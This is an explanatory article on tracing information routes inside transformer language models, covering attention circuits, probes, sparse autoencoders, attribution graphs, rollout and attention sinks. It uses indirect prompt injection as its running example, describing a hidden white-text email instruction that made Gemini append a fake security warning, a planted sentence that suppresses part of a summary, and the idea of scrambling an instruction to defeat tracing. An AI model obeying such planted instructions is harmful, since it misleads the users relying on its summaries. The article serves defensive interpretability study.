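# Tracing How Information Is Routed Through Language Models

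## How information moves inside a transformer

A large language model takes in a text and produces a continuation of it. Researchers who study information routing try to find out which parts of the text the model drew on and what path that information took to the output. This matters for email assistants, for example. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw that a researcher reported to 0DIN, a programme that collects reports of weaknesses in AI models. An attacker could hide an instruction in an email by writing it in white text on a white background. When the recipient asked Google's Gemini to summarise the email, the summary ended with a fake security warning that appeared to come from Google.

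In that case the planted sentence clearly affected the answer, but other cases are harder to judge. If a planted sentence asks the assistant to leave out a paragraph about a price increase, and the summary omits it, the model may have followed the instruction or may have left the paragraph out because it was minor. The summary reads the same either way. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists incorrect summaries and suppressed sources among the harms that researchers have demonstrated, and warns that users may not notice them. To tell whether the model followed the instruction, one has to look at what happened between the email and the summary.

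An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in material a model will process, to displace the user's task. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction in. The model should obey the user's request, which is a trusted instruction, and treat untrusted content, such as an email, only as data. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave an early account of the indirect attack and argued that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect injection by authority, as text gaining influence over a system that its source has no right to direct.

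The model itself has no barrier between the two kinds of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Training and filters make attacks less likely to succeed, but Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone.

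### Positions, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The application's instructions, the user's request and the email form one sequence of tokens, and a token's place in that sequence is its position. The model, a type of neural network called a transformer, turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) picture this stack as a column over each token, from 12 to 96 or more layers high.

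Each layer changes the vector at a token's position only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After any layer, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so information can remain at a position for many layers before another component uses it.

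The model converts the vector at the top of the last column into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one of those tokens. That token joins the sequence and gets its own column, and the process repeats. The early words of a summary therefore become input for the later ones, so a planted sentence can affect the end of the summary by changing the beginning.

Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feedforward layer). In the original transformer the MLP computes

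$$\text{MLP}(x_i) = \text{ReLU}(x_i W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

where $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$, the $W$s and $b$s are numbers fixed in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The only input is $x_i$. The MLP can transform what is already at a position, for instance by turning the name of a city into the country it lies in, but it has no access to any other column. The same holds for the normalisation step, which rescales one vector at a time.

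Suppose, then, that someone switched off attention throughout the model. The next token would depend on the last token and its place in the sequence, and the email could contain anything at all without changing the result. Elhage and colleagues work through the simplest version, a model with no layers, which can learn only which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). MLPs would make that function more elaborate without giving it anything more to work on. Whatever the email contributes to the summary has to pass through an attention head. (Some models also choose among several MLPs for each token, and engineers call that choice routing too, but this selection of experts in mixture-of-experts models is a different thing from the movement of information between positions and layers.)

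### What one attention head computes

An attention head reads from a set of positions and writes a weighted mixture of what it read to the current position. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, and each worked with vectors of 64 numbers, while the residual stream's vectors had 512.

For each position the head first computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value.

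$$q_i = x_i W_Q \qquad k_j = x_j W_K \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The query belongs to the position doing the reading, $i$. Keys and values belong to the positions it might read from, $j$. The head then scores each possible source by multiplying query and key entry by entry and adding up the products, with a scaling factor that depends on the key's length $d_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

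A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and a last matrix converts the result to the width of the residual stream:

$$a_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O$$

If the scores for three source positions are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first position supplies about two thirds of the mixture.

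The condition $j \le i$ means that a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. In the email, the internal states before the planted sentence are therefore the same whether or not the sentence is there, and any effect must appear at the sentence itself or after it.

Softmax also never returns an exact zero. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, stress that a standard attention head therefore cannot completely disconnect any earlier position. Some information from the planted sentence will nearly always reach the answer, whether the sentence is harmful or harmless, so it is more useful to ask how much arrived and what it changed.

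### Where a head reads and what it copies

The matrices in these equations work in pairs. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,(W_Q W_K^{\top})\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} \qquad\qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\; x_j\,(W_V W_O)$$

Elhage and colleagues call the part of the head built on $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads from. The part built on $W_V W_O$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. The two share no parameters. Once the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are set, the effect of a source depends only on its vector and the OV circuit.

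This division causes a mistake that Elhage and colleagues often found in small models. Suppose a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The QK circuit matches "in" or "at" with the earlier "keep". The OV circuit then acts only on "keep", so it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" whichever preposition came after it. The head therefore necessarily makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely too.

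The separation also makes it possible to run a model, record all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed. In a model that has only attention layers, the scores for the next token are then a linear function of the input tokens, so each token's contribution can be computed separately and the contributions add up. MLPs break this linearity, and Elhage and colleagues report much less success in understanding them.

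For the email, this split means that a large attention weight on the planted sentence shows that a head reads from it, but not what the head copies. The head may copy the sentence's language or tone without copying the command.

### The grid and its routes

A transformer's computation can be drawn as a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) treat this grid as a graph whose nodes are the states at each position and whose edges are the operations that connect them. The residual stream and the MLPs carry information up a column, and only attention heads carry it between columns. A route is a chain of these connections that carries information to an output.

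In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) count 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges in the grid for an input of only 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. By their definitions, all but about 9,300 of those edges belong to attention heads.

A much smaller model, with three positions, two layers and one head per layer, shows how the routes add up. Position 1 holds a token of the planted sentence, position 3 is the last position, and position 2 lies between them. At each layer, information either stays at its position or the head moves it to a later one. A head can also read from its own position, and an MLP can transform the information there, but the count ignores both because neither moves information between positions. Three routes lead from position 1 to position 3, and the last column of the table gives each an invented weight.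 The last position reads from position 1 with a weight of only 0.05 in each layer, position 2 reads from position 1 with a weight of 0.5 in the first layer, and the last position reads from position 2 with a weight of 0.6 in the second.

| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Route | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| moves from 1 to 3 | stays at 3 | direct | 0.05 |
| stays at 1 | moves from 1 to 3 | direct | 0.05 |
| moves from 1 to 2 | moves from 2 to 3 | relayed | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |

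Attention weights multiply along a route, and here the product for the relayed route is three times the total for the two direct routes. The last position's two direct attention weights to the planted token are 0.05 each, so someone who checked only those might conclude that the token hardly mattered. The products are a rough guide, since the OV circuits along a route can amplify a vector or erase it.

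The same count appears in the algebra. Write $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the tables of attention weights in the two layers, $W_1$ and $W_2$ for the OV matrices, and $x$ for the input vectors. Without MLPs and normalisation, the final states are

$$x + A_1 x W_1 + A_2 x W_2 + A_2 A_1 x W_1 W_2$$

The first term represents each token going straight up its own column. The next two represent single heads, and the last represents the relay. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the same expansion and, like Elhage and colleagues, calls the last term a virtual attention head, because two heads in sequence act like one head with its own weights and OV matrix.

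In a deeper model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, there are $\binom{L}{k}H^k$ ways to pass through exactly $k$ heads (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021, *Attention is not all you need*). Counting routes between two particular positions with $m$ others between them also involves choosing the $k-1$ intermediate stops, which multiplies the figure by $\binom{m}{k-1}$. In the model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, the first of 100 tokens has 1,024 direct routes to the last position, one for each head, and 49,774,592 routes with a single stop.

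Relay positions pick up information from a source position and pass it on. They complicate experiments that block a single connection, because the information can still arrive by another route. They also limit what the last position can control. Lee and Clark point out that the last position's own attention weights govern its direct connection to a source, but when it reads from a relay position, it receives a mixture and cannot separate out what came from the source. They derive an upper limit on how sensitive a later state is to an earlier one, which sums over both direct and relayed routes. This limit does not establish how much information trained models actually relay.

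In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, virtual attention heads contributed little, though they suspect that these matter more in larger models. They did find first-layer heads passing information to second-layer heads through the QK circuit. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A again. A first-layer head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of B now also holds information about A. In the second layer, a head at the later A matches its query against that information, reads from the position of B, and raises the probability that B comes next. Elhage and colleagues call this second head an induction head. The first A affects the prediction by determining where the induction head reads, without the head having to copy A itself. Large models also form many induction heads.

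A production model provides a clearer example of a relay. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They worked with features, which are directions in the model's internal states that each represent one recognisable property. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the rhyme, active at the word "it", had helped activate them. The researchers then suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", trying one position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed others. The method also takes the model's attention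 weights as given, so it can trace the rhyme through the line break but can't explain why later heads read from there.

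## What a description of features leaves out

Before Lindsey and colleagues could trace anything through the line break in the rhyming couplet, they had to know that one direction in the model's states stood for "rabbit" and another for "habit". Much interpretability research aims to find labels like these for what a model's internal states represent. But even if we could label everything in every state, we would not know which parts the output depended on or how they got there. A complete map of which heads read from which positions would also be insufficient, because it would not show what the states represent.

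### Probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal states. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a translation model that receives either English or French. Researchers run many sentences through the model, record its states at one layer, and train the probe to identify the input language from those states alone. The translation model does not change. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number in the state $h$ by a weight from a list $w$ and base their answer on the sum $w \cdot h$. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier might work out a property that the model itself could not.

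A linear probe can recover the board from a model trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello, classifying each square as empty, belonging to the player whose turn it is, or belonging to the opponent. But a probe detects only what researchers train it to detect, and sometimes it picks up a correlated property instead. Yetman describes probes that could tell true statements from false ones in the language model LLaMA, but whose accuracy collapsed on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance.

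A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a property chosen in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each state as a sum of a few features, which it picks from a large dictionary. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, give the standard form:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

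The vector $z$ has one entry per feature, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature's direction. Training brings the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$ while keeping almost all entries of $z$ at zero. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose states have 2,304 numbers, Laptev and colleagues used dictionaries of about 16,000 features. After training, researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

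The resulting dictionaries are useful but not unique. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that two autoencoders that start from different random numbers often share fewer than half their features. A feature may also be inactive when the property it represents is present. For example, one that seems to stand for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for that word activates instead.

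A transcoder has the same structure, but it takes the state that enters an MLP and predicts what the MLP will add. It therefore describes a step of the computation and not just a state. Like the MLP, it works within a single column.

Laptev and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders "do not explain how these features interact", and they tried to address this by matching features across neighbouring layers. For each feature, they looked for a similar direction in the previous layer, in the MLP's output and in the attention output. If only the attention output has a match, an attention head probably wrote the feature in that layer. The match does not show which position the head read from.

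### Readable but unused

A probe can detect a property that the model never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. The researchers trained a probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with a new probe on what was left until no linear probe did better than always giving the most common answer. Then they checked how well BERT could still predict words.

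Elazar and colleagues' probes could identify a word's part of speech with 84% accuracy, and whether a phrase began at that word with 86%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 32% and 59%, respectively. Deleting part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 57% to 33%, while deleting equally many random directions left it at 55%. Deleting information about where phrases begin lowered it by less than one percentage point. The deletion came just before BERT's final prediction step, so, as they note, BERT may have used this information in an earlier layer.

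Some information that a model doesn't use comes in with its input. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes could still read tense from these models with about 80% accuracy. Much of this accuracy probably came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with, since probes reached only 60 to 63% on models that started with random vectors.

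Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a task where the steps of a possible solution are known exactly. They trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. The input gives the number $N$, the base $B$ and the digit's place $D$, counting from zero on the right. The answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

In base 16, for example, both digits of 255 have the value 15, so the answer is 15 for both $D=0$ and $D=1$. Three separately trained models averaged 99.83% on combinations of number and base not seen in training.

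The formula suggests these steps: compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down and take the remainder. Since $D$ comes last in the input, information from $N$ and $B$ is available at its position. The probes found the first steps there, predicting $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient $N/B^D$ with 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Linear predictions from the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.25 and 0.50. These results could mean that the model computes the quotient at $D$'s position and that heads then carry it to the output.

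To check this, Darade and Thorat used patching, replacing an internal state with one from another run. They replaced only the keys and values that the output positions read from $D$'s column and left the column itself unchanged. If the heads were carrying the quotient, patching in keys and values from a run with a different $N$ should have changed the answer. It never did, and neither did patching from a run with a different $B$. When the other run differed only in $D$, the model switched to that run's answer 99.84% of the time. So the output positions read $D$ from that column and did not use the quotient.

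A search for a smaller set of connections gave a similar result. The models still got 93.4% of answers right with about 28% of the connections between positions kept. In this reduced network, $N$, $B$ and $D$ travelled mostly by separate routes and came together only at the output positions.

Probes could read the quotient fairly well even before training, which partly explains why it was there. Darade and Thorat also suggest that a transformer applies the same MLP weights at every position, so a calculation needed at the output may also run elsewhere, where nothing uses the result. They did not work out what happens at the output positions, so the models may still follow the formula there. The models are also small and perform a single task.

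The gap is less clear in a general-purpose model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to split a probe for truth into features. Some of the features with the most weight in the probe also strongly influenced the model's answer. Removing 16 of these flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the difference shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The probe had therefore picked up a mixture of features, some of which drove the answers.

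Models also differ in how strongly a feature affects their output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods could recover a word's broader category in all four models tested. In Qwen3 14B, though, changing the relevant directions often had only a weak effect on its predicted words.

### Attribution graphs and fixed attention

Attribution graphs go further than probes, because they connect features to each other and to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the version that the rhyming study used. They first replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. They then run a prompt and hold the attention weights fixed, as Elhage and colleagues did, along with the normalisation.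 This makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from source to target, through the residual stream and the OV circuits. The input to any feature is the sum of the arrows pointing to it.

The replacement only approximates the original model. For an 18-layer test model, it predicted the same next token as the original on half of the prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error terms that make up the difference exactly but are themselves unexplained. They then remove the less important nodes and check what remains by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model. The predicted effects of these changes were reasonably accurate a few layers later, but much less so many layers later.

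An arrow between two positions shows that a feature at the first contributed to a feature at the second through some head. As in the rhyming study, it can't show why the head read from the first position. Ameisen and colleagues describe a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The graph doesn't show the induction head matching the two occurrences of "Aunt".

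The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the tokens around option B, but left out the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct. In further experiments, the researchers found features that were active on correct answers and strongly affected the model's choice, but they could only guess how these features direct attention.

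Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless". They chose main examples in which the interesting part of the computation lay outside the attention weights. As one remedy, they propose explaining an attention head's scores through pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side.

In the example of the email whose summary leaves out a price increase, suppose the planted sentence makes the attention heads take less information from the paragraph about the price. An attribution graph would show weak arrows from that paragraph and no arrow for the planted sentence's effect on the attention weights. The omission would look the same as if the model had classed the paragraph as unimportant.

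It can also be hard to trace how a model processes unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from. An attacker might make a planted instruction just as hard to trace by scrambling it the same way.

### What a route leaves out

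A description of a route is also incomplete if it leaves out what the route carries. Darade and Thorat first blocked the output positions from reading $D$'s position in every layer, and accuracy fell to 32%. This showed that the connection mattered, but the heads could have been carrying $D$, the quotient or both. They could tell these apart only because the formula and the probes had given them candidates for what the connection might carry. Barez and colleagues make the general point that locating a component with a strong effect does not reveal how the model represents or computes the relevant information.

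There is also good evidence that some representations drive behaviour. In steering experiments, researchers add a vector $v$ to a state while the model is running:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A vector for refusal, for example, is the average state on prompts that the model refuses minus the average state on prompts that it answers. Barez and colleagues report that intervening along this direction can strongly change how often a model refuses.

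Yetman describes two more cases. In the Othello model, researchers added a vector that changed a square from "yours" to "mine", and the model then predicted moves that fitted the altered board. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its original value. The model then mentioned the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and described itself as the bridge.

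The Othello result is the more informative of the two because the moves changed in the specific way the label predicted. Setting a feature to ten times its value shows how the model can use the feature, but the model may not use it that way on an ordinary prompt. Barez and colleagues also warn that an added vector may change several features at once, or act through pathways that have little to do with its label.

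Deleting a state may also change nothing even though the model was using it, if another state carries the same information. Yetman compares this to a house set on fire by burning grease and a lightning strike at the same moment, when either alone would have burned it down. A deletion that has no effect, as with the phrase boundaries in BERT, is therefore weaker evidence than a large effect would be. Experiments that block a route have the same weakness because of relay positions.

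### Where the two approaches meet

Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something:

- The state carries information about it.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables behaviour that holds up when circumstances change a little.
- The state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. Someone who navigates by the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

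A probe tests the first condition. Yetman argues that a simple probe can also establish the second, because the network is much more complex than the probe and could use anything the probe can read. But in a transformer, whether the system can exploit a piece of information also depends partly on how it is routed. A researcher can attach a probe at any position, whereas an output position gets information from another column only if a head reads from that column and its OV circuit copies the relevant part. In Darade and Thorat's models, later layers at $D$'s position could have used the quotient, but the heads reading from that position did not pass it on in a form that affected the answer. For the same reason, a probe that detects a planted instruction in the email does not show that the instruction affected the summary.

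What a state represents can also determine the route. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small models to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was and how far apart two brackets were, but deleting those directions had almost no effect. Blocking the one connection from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random connection. Interventions on the queries and keys showed that the depth and distance directions still help determine where the head reads. The model probably uses them to choose the connection, even though it can usually close brackets correctly without them.

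For a given output, the two approaches answer different questions:

| Question | Probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders | Attention weights, blocking and patching |
|---|---|---|
| Does a state carry information about a property? | Yes, if a simple probe can read it. A failed probe proves little. | No |
| What else does the state carry? | Partly. The list of features varies from one dictionary to another. | No |
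| Which positions did the output depend on? | No | Yes, though a second route can hide the effect of blocking the first. |
| What did a head copy from a position? | They suggest candidates. | Attention weights can't show this. Patching can, if the two runs differ only in the property of interest. |
| Why did a head read from that position? | Not while the attention weights are fixed. Features can help to explain the head's scores. | No. They show where the head read and whether it mattered. |
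| Did the model use a property that a probe can read? | Only with an experiment that changes or deletes it. | Only if the experiment isolates that property from everything else on the route. |

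## Following attention weights and the vectors they carry

Tracing a route takes the least computation when you run the model once, record its internal states, and work backwards from the output without changing anything. Attention weights are the obvious place to start, since they give the share of an attention head's total weight that goes to each position. By 2019, researchers commonly coloured the words of a text by attention weight and presented the darkest words as the reason for a model's prediction.

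### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on an older kind of model, which ran a recurrent network over the text in both directions and then combined the resulting states with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if the weights explained the prediction, the weights should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

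Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the output. They compared the weights with the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in a word's input, and with leave-one-out, which deletes the word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. In one negative review, the model put much of its attention weight on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the model's score for the review stayed at 0.01.

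The correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model without the recurrent network. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network lowers the correlation because it mixes words together before the attention layer processes them. A large weight then points to a position whose state already contains information from other words. Every transformer layer above the first has the same problem.

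Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights by hand, separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. Some of the tasks did not need attention. When they forced the model to weight all words equally, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

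They then gave the trained model's attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905, compared with 0.863 when it weighted all words equally and 0.888 when it learned its own weights. They also trained a model to make the same predictions as the original, but with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. With those weights, the simpler network scored 0.700. On hospital records of anaemia, though, the deliberately different weights worked as well as the originals. So attention weights often contain information about which words matter, but you can't tell from them alone whether a particular prediction depended on a particular word.

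*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) tried to resolve the dispute by arguing that anyone who wants to know which input words matter most should use saliency methods, such as gradients, which researchers designed for that purpose. This is reasonable advice for ranking words. But a saliency score for a planted sentence gives only its total effect on the summary, not the positions the information passed through, so researchers interested in routes kept working with attention.

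### Attention rollout

In a transformer, the weights of a single layer miss everything that arrived through relay positions. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, therefore combined the weights of all layers. They first average each layer's attention weights over its heads, which gives a matrix $W$. The residual stream also carries each position's own state upwards, so they add the identity matrix $I$ and halve the result to make each row sum to 1 again:

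$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the bottom layer to the top:

$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)}\,\tilde{A}^{(l-1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(1)} = A^{(1)}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $\tilde{A}^{(l)}$ is the share of position $i$'s state after layer $l$ that rollout assigns to input token $j$. Matrix multiplication sums the products of the weights along every route from token $j$ to position $i$, so the share includes routes through other positions as well as direct ones.

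In the three-position model from the first section, the direct weights were 0.05 in each layer and those along the relayed route were 0.5 and 0.6. Rollout gives the planted token a share of

$$0.025 \times 1 \;+\; 0.3 \times 0.25 \;+\; 0.675 \times 0.025 \;\approx\; 0.117$$

The middle term is the relayed route, which supplies almost two thirds of the total.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and a standard algorithm finds the largest total flow from a token to a later state.

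"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The paper measured how much each word mattered by replacing the words one at a time with an "unknown" token. In the last layer, the raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this measure, while rollout reached 0.71 and attention flow 0.70. The advantage almost disappeared when DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified the sentiment of sentences, where all three methods had correlations between 0.09 and 0.14 with the gradient.

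The six-layer model let every position read from the whole sentence. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout is biased towards the first tokens in models whose positions can read only from themselves and earlier positions, as in today's chatbots. The first position can read only from itself, so any share rollout assigns to it stays there for the rest of the calculation. If every other position gave the first one a weight of 0.8, rollout would move 40% of the remaining share to it at each layer. After ten layers, all the other tokens together would keep less than 1%. Weights of this size are common in large language models.

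### Counting the vector as well as the weight

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it leaves out what the heads copy. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that a head's output is a sum with one vector per source, $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $f(x_j)$ is the OV circuit's output for the source's state, $x_j W_V W_O$, plus a constant. They proposed measuring each source's contribution by the length of its weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. By this measure, a source with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, more than five times the 0.09 contributed by a source with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1.

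BERT's input includes a special token that marks where a passage ends, and many of its heads give this separator very large weights. Earlier researchers were puzzled that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and found that the separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. A head that attends mostly to the separator therefore adds very little to the residual stream.

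BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), whereas attention weight had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched words in the two languages more accurately with vector lengths than with attention weights.

Length is still a crude measure, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, yet their lengths would count both as large contributions.

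### Attention sinks

Large language models show an extreme version of BERT's attention to separator tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that above the first two layers of Llama-2-7B, heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it was. They called such tokens attention sinks. They argue that because softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, the head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is easy to learn as a default because every later position can attend to it.

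Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to the special token that marks the start of the text. In Google's Gemma 7B, they also studied a head that attends strongly to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start token otherwise. The start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head adds almost nothing when the previous token isn't an apostrophe.

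*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern for values more generally. The first token's keys are also short, which would lower its attention scores, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which raises the scores. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little.

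A sink can contribute very little and still be essential. Xiao and colleagues limited Llama-2-13B to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book, so the first tokens eventually dropped out. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on a sink, removing the sink multiplies every other weight by five. The length of the sink's vector doesn't capture this effect, because it measures what the sink adds when the weights are fixed.

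*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts two views in the literature about what sinks are for. One is that a sink is an empty position for heads with nothing to read. The other is that the model stores information there for later. A sink at the first token can't store information from the rest of the prompt, because it can't read later tokens. A sink further along could store information from the tokens before it.

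Barbero and colleagues suggest that sinks also help by limiting how much positions mix. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model's states if they had removed the start token.

The first position can read only from itself, which may also help to create the sink. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) imposed the same restriction on position 16. In Llama-3.2-3B, the proportion of heads that gave position 16 an average weight above 0.3 rose from 0.1% to 74%. The intervention created sinks in all five models they tested, though its effect was much weaker in Mistral-7B. Changing the position information in the first token's key did not substantially weaken the sink in any of the models.

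Some recent models, including Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss, have designs meant to reduce sinks. One design adds a gate that can shrink a head's output to zero, so the head no longer needs a sink. This makes attention maps look cleaner, but a large weight still contributes nothing if the gate is closed.

### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita built a method that avoids both the bias of rollout and the problem that long vectors can cancel each other out. It searches backwards from the output through the grid of positions and layers and keeps only the connections that contributed enough.

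Each position has two nodes per layer, one for its state after the attention heads have written to it and one for its state after the MLP. Every node is a sum of vectors. The state after the MLP is the previous state plus the MLP's output. The state after attention is the previous state plus one vector for each combination of head and source position, as in Kobayashi and colleagues' formula:

$$x_i^{A} = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^{h}_{ij}\, f^{h}(x_j)$$

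A layer with 32 heads that reads from 100 positions therefore adds 3,200 separate vectors to the last position.

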